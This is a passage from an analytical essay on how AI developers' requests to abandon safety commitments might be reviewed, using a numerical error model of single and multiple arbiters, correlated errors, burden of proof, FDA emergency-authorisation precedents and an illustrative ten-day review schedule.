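Holding a release for a few days mainly requires speed, so it suits a board's safety committee. A hold needs much less evidence than a final refusal because a mistaken hold does little damage. In the error model that compared a developer with an outsider, each day's wait was a loss of 0.4 units and a wrongful permission was a loss of 100. A three-day hold loses at most 1.2 units, so it is worth imposing if it has more than about a 1.2% chance of preventing a bad release. Several bodies could each be allowed to impose a hold alone, provided the rules cap the total length of the holds.

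The most independent judges available should decide whether a developer may abandon a safety commitment, because a wrongful permission is so hard to reverse. Trustees or a regulator could be the judges. The developer's executives would argue for permission but have no vote.

Courts and auditors who took no part in the decision are better suited to reviewing it afterwards, since people who approved a release have a reason to conclude that it went well. Courts are slow, but that matters less at this stage. A judge who finds a year later that executives lied about a rival's model can still punish them, which gives other developers a reason not to lie.

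### What a second veto adds

Under the error model's assumptions, 60% of excuses were bad and each wrongful refusal caused a loss of 20 units. With one outside arbiter who accepted 20% of bad excuses and rejected 30% of good ones, the expected loss was 14.4 units, not counting losses from delay.

Suppose that two such arbiters must both consent and that their errors are independent. They both accept a bad excuse with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They both accept a good excuse with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so a good excuse fails with probability 0.51.

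Expected loss = (0.6 × 0.04 × 100) + (0.4 × 0.51 × 20) = 2.4 + 4.08 = 6.48

Adding a second arbiter with a veto more than halves the loss, even though the two together reject just over half of all good excuses. The reduction of 7.92 units is equivalent to the loss from about twenty days of delay, so the arbiters should work at the same time. If one waited for the other to finish and then took three weeks, the delay would cancel the benefit.

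Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, give a test for whether a second review is worthwhile. They compare an organisation in which two fallible people must both approve a project with one in which either can approve it alone. The right choice depends on what should happen when the two disagree. If a project with one vote for and one against is still worth accepting, requiring both approvals would wrongly reject it.

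In the example, the arbiters split on 32% of bad excuses and 42% of good ones. Permitting every split case would cause 19.2 units of harm and save 3.36, so permission should be refused when the arbiters split. Permitting split cases would be better if each wrongful permission caused less than 17.5 units of harm, which might be true if a rival's release really had made most of the danger unavoidable.

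Other voting rules are possible. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) describes the basic trade-off, in which a committee that requires wider agreement approves fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. With the same invented figures and independent errors:

| Who must consent | Bad excuses accepted | Good excuses refused | Expected loss before delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter | 20% | 30% | 14.4 |
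| Both of two | 4% | 51% | 6.48 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 21.6% | 7.97 |
| All of three | 0.8% | 65.7% | 5.74 |
| All of four | 0.16% | 76.0% | 6.18 |

A third veto saves only 0.74 units, and two extra days of delay would cancel that gain. A fourth makes the result worse even if it adds no delay. Requiring two votes out of three looks attractive because it makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single arbiter and refuses far fewer good excuses than two arbiters who each have a veto. But it needs a third competent arbiter, and there are few to choose from.

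### Why arbiters make the same mistakes

These gains depend on the arbiters making different mistakes. If they err on exactly the same cases, two arbiters accept 20% of bad excuses and refuse 30% of good ones, just as one would. The loss returns to 14.4, and the developer may have waited longer for nothing. Between these extremes,

Expected loss = 6.48 + 7.92r

where r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

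The most likely reason for shared errors is that both arbiters rely on the developer's evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) criticises the classic argument that a large enough jury of reasonably competent people will almost certainly reach the right verdict. That argument assumes that the jurors' votes are connected only through the truth about the case, but in courtrooms and many expert panels they are also connected through shared evidence. Adding jurors can then correct individual misreadings of the evidence, but it can't correct for misleading evidence.

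Suppose that for 15% of bad excuses, the developer's file contains a mistake that would mislead any competent reader, such as a flawed comparison with the rival's model. Both arbiters accept those excuses. If each still accepts 20% of bad excuses overall, and their other errors are independent, the pair accepts about 15.3%, nearly four times the 4% in the original calculation. Ten arbiters reading the same file would still accept at least 15%.

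The arbiters can remedy this by collecting some of their own evidence. Back-checks in the Gujarat experiment could expose false readings because a second team took its own measurements. In an AI developer's case, one arbiter might commission a new attack on the safeguard while another has someone test the rival's model. The arbiters should also write down provisional verdicts before discussing the case. Otherwise, the more confident arbiter may persuade the other, or each may check less carefully because it expects the other to catch any mistakes.

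AI models could read a long confidential file in minutes, and a developer might offer the verdicts of several models as extra opinions. But AI judges also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among individually accurate models and among those from the same developer. Two human arbiters who used the same company's model to summarise the file might therefore unknowingly share its mistakes, which would be especially awkward if that company were asking for permission.

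### Who has to prove what, and by when

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. On the model's figures, an arbiter should grant permission only if it is at least five-sixths sure that the excuse is good, the counterpart of the one-in-six threshold for a court order. That favours putting the burden on the developer. Doing so also gives the developer a reason to hand over its file, because the arbiter can count missing evidence against the developer.

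Putting the burden on the developer is less fair when only the rival has the evidence, for example about whether the rival monitors its users. If an institute or a common auditor has access to the rival, the rules could require that body to find out. If nobody has access, someone must bear the uncertainty, and on these figures it should still be the developer.

Arbiters also miss deadlines, so the rules need to specify what happens if they do. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the two arbiters fail to answer in time, and silence counts as consent. Their rate of wrongful permission rises from 4% to 28%, and the developer has an incentive to delay them by sending more documents than they can review. If silence counts as refusal, the arbiters can block a good request by doing nothing.

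American medicines law treats official silence as approval in some cases but not in others. When a company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which category its product belongs to, the agency has 60 days to answer. If it doesn't, the company's own recommendation stands, and the agency can then change it only with the company's consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence. But a company can't sell an unapproved drug in an emergency just because the agency hasn't replied. It makes sense to treat silence as approval on questions of paperwork but not on questions of safety.

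If the arbiters miss their deadline for ruling on an AI release, the developer could be allowed to supply a small group of vetted customers but no one else. To keep the developer from gaining this permission by withholding documents, the time limit should start only when the arbiters have the complete file.

### Emergency authorisation of medicines

The FDA's emergency authorisations are an example of a fast interim decision followed by a fuller one. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360bbb–3* (2021) lets officials authorise an unapproved product during a declared emergency if they can reasonably believe it "may be effective". Its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. Officials can restrict who distributes the product and who receives it. They must set conditions for reporting side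 effects as far as the emergency allows, review the authorisation periodically and publish their reasons. They can revoke it when the criteria are no longer met.

Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, which the FDA authorised in three weeks, shows the system working well. Outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour the day before the authorisation, according to *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use* (Mezher, 2020). After a fuller review, the FDA approved the vaccine in August 2021. By then, it had inspected manufacturing sites and had at least six months of safety data for about 12,000 recipients. It had also found an increased risk of heart inflammation, particularly in the week after the second dose, and it required Pfizer and BioNTech to keep studying this. The emergency authorisation was not free of politics, though. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the White House put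 immense pressure on the FDA to finish before the weekend.

The FDA's authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for Covid-19 patients shows what can go wrong. Another agency in the FDA's department requested the authorisation on 28 March 2020, and the FDA granted it the same day. The evidence included laboratory results, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a French study of 20. The FDA limited the drug to hospital patients who couldn't join a clinical trial. Medical authorities immediately complained about the lack of evidence, as Wechsler (2020) recounts in *FDA Seeks to Restore Credibility with EUA Revocation for HCQ*.

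The agency revoked the authorisation 79 days later. FDA (2020) explained that a large randomised trial had found no benefit and that the agency was still receiving reports of serious heart problems. Its scientists had also reassessed laboratory studies it had relied on in March, and concluded that the authorised doses were unlikely to affect the virus. Fuller review corrected the decision, but a few more days of scrutiny at the start might have caught part of the error.

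Provisional permissions also tend to last. Edo, Kawano and Maeda (2024), in *Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency*, followed 23 drugs that the FDA had authorised for Covid-19. By July 2023, five had full approval, five had lost their authorisation or had it discontinued, and 13 were still under emergency authorisation. The American law sets no fixed end date for these authorisations. The declaration behind them dates from March 2020 and will end on 29 June 2027, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

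A longer-running FDA scheme, which approves some cancer drugs on early evidence, has the same problem. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 drug uses that the agency provisionally approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had been confirmed, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were unresolved. Withdrawal typically took 3.8 years, compared with 3.1 years for confirmation.

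The comparison with AI is imperfect. Doctors must normally tell patients that they can refuse an emergency drug, but the strangers whom a dangerous model might harm have no such choice. Many developers would also fail a requirement that customers have no adequate alternative, because customers could keep using an older model. Even emergency review is often slow compared with the ten-day case. Edo and colleagues put the median at 64.5 days in the United States, although it was 14 in Britain.

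### Permissions that expire, and rules that last

A permission to abandon a safety commitment should expire automatically after a short time. The developer would then need new evidence to renew it, whereas with an open-ended permission the arbiter would have to make the case for revoking it. The European Union partly follows this approach with medicines, where conditional approvals last one year and must then be renewed.

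If the harm from a wrongful permission built up evenly over the fifty days at issue in the ten-day case, a fourteen-day permission would reduce it from 100 units to 28. That assumption is optimistic, because people who wanted to misuse the model might hurry. Expiry also achieves little if people have already downloaded the weights, because the developer can't recall them.

Publishing reasons also helps. Doctors could see from the FDA's explanation which evidence for hydroxychloroquine had failed. If an arbiter published its reasons for excusing an AI developer, other developers would also learn which excuses are likely to succeed. If two arbiters published separately, readers could check whether both had relied on the same weak test. The arbiters might have to redact some evidence, but they could still identify the claim that decided the case.

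Dividing the decision doesn't help if the developer can change the rules once it expects to lose. Anthropic's board can delete the LTBT trustees' veto after consulting them, and the same gap would exist in any divided arrangement that the developer could amend alone. The simplest protection is to judge each request under the rules in force when the developer made it. The arbiters should also have to consent to any reduction in their powers.

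A statute would give the arbiter stronger protection, since only a legislature could amend it. But a statute can also shield an arbiter too much from the courts. American law, for example, leaves emergency authorisations to the agency's discretion, so courts have little room to review them. An AI arbiter should be safe from the developer's amendments but still answer to a court if it ignores its own rules.

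### Whether many vetoes cause paralysis

A developer that has to satisfy a committee, two arbiters and perhaps a judge may never get an answer while its rivals keep releasing models. This worry underlies Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. On this view, a wrongful refusal does much more harm than fifty days of lost sales, because it may let a company with no safety commitments take the lead.

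In the model, if the judges' errors are independent, two vetoes remain better than one until a wrongful refusal does about 114 units of harm, compared with 100 for a wrongful permission. Someone who believes that holding back a careful developer is that much worse than releasing a dangerous model should therefore reject the second veto. For everyone else, the case against it depends on delay and shared errors. Both are serious problems, but deadlines can limit delay, and giving the judges separate evidence can reduce shared errors.

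A better answer to the competitive worry is to have one arbiter, or one pair of arbiters, judge all developers. Suppose four developers have the same bad excuse, and each independently has a 70% chance of accepting it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%, and the others can then cite a rival's actual release as their excuse. Sah and Stiglitz observe that the case for requiring several approvals may be stronger when one organisation's decisions affect the value of others' projects.

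With a common arbiter, a developer that has to wait knows that its competitors face the same rule. If half the loss from a wrongful refusal came from falling behind them, that loss would drop from 20 units to 10, and the expected loss with two vetoes would drop from 6.48 to 4.44. The arbiter could also demand evidence from those competitors. Anthropic, which favours this kind of third-party judgement, suggests that a developer might submit one analysis for a broad category of models, which would spare it from making a new case for every release.

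A common arbiter would not remove all the pressure, because its authority would stop at some border. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom, but a developer can't count on that happening soon. A common arbiter's mistakes would also affect every developer. One wrongful permission could release the whole industry from a commitment, which would increase the incentive to capture the arbiter.

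### The ten-day case, day by day

The following arrangement is illustrative, and no developer uses it. It assumes that the developer and its rival agreed in advance to give a government institute access to their models and let it report its conclusions without revealing trade secrets. Auditors already work inside the developer. Trustees and a public regulator must both consent to an early release.

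| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer files its request, its evidence and a list of the weaknesses in its own case. The rules in force that day apply until the ruling. |
| 2 | The board's safety committee holds the release while the others work. |
| 2–6 | The auditors attack the interim safeguard. The institute compares the two models and checks the rival's safeguards. The teams don't share drafts. |
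| 7 | Both teams report, and the developer has a day to correct factual errors. |
| 8–9 | The trustees and the regulator write separate verdicts before seeing each other's. |
| 10 | They publish their ruling and reasons. If either has missed the deadline, the developer may supply only vetted customers. |
| 24 | Any permission, including one that arose by default, expires unless both renew it. |
| 60 | The safeguard is ready for the outside test that the developer originally promised. |
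| After the test | Different auditors review the decision, and a court can hear claims that the developer misled anyone. |

Suppose the auditors find that the interim safeguard stops most attacks but misses a few serious ones. The institute finds that the rival's model is just as capable, but that the rival quietly bans users it catches seeking help with weapons. The developer's claim that the rival has no safeguard is wrong, though it may have been an honest mistake. The trustees would still allow a general release, but the regulator would not, so the general release must wait. Both accept a fourteen-day release to vetted customers, with a duty to report attempted misuse. Three renewals would cover the time until the outside test.

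The trustees and the regulator have read the same two reports, so their errors will probably overlap more than in the simple calculation. They could reduce the overlap by each asking the auditors and the institute their own questions, but nine days leave little time for new tests.

If the rival were a foreign company that refused access, the institute could test only the rival's public model. The developer could not then prove that the rival had no monitoring. Even if its claims about the rival were true, the developer would have to wait or release only to vetted customers, unless its interim safeguard was good enough to justify full release regardless of the rival.
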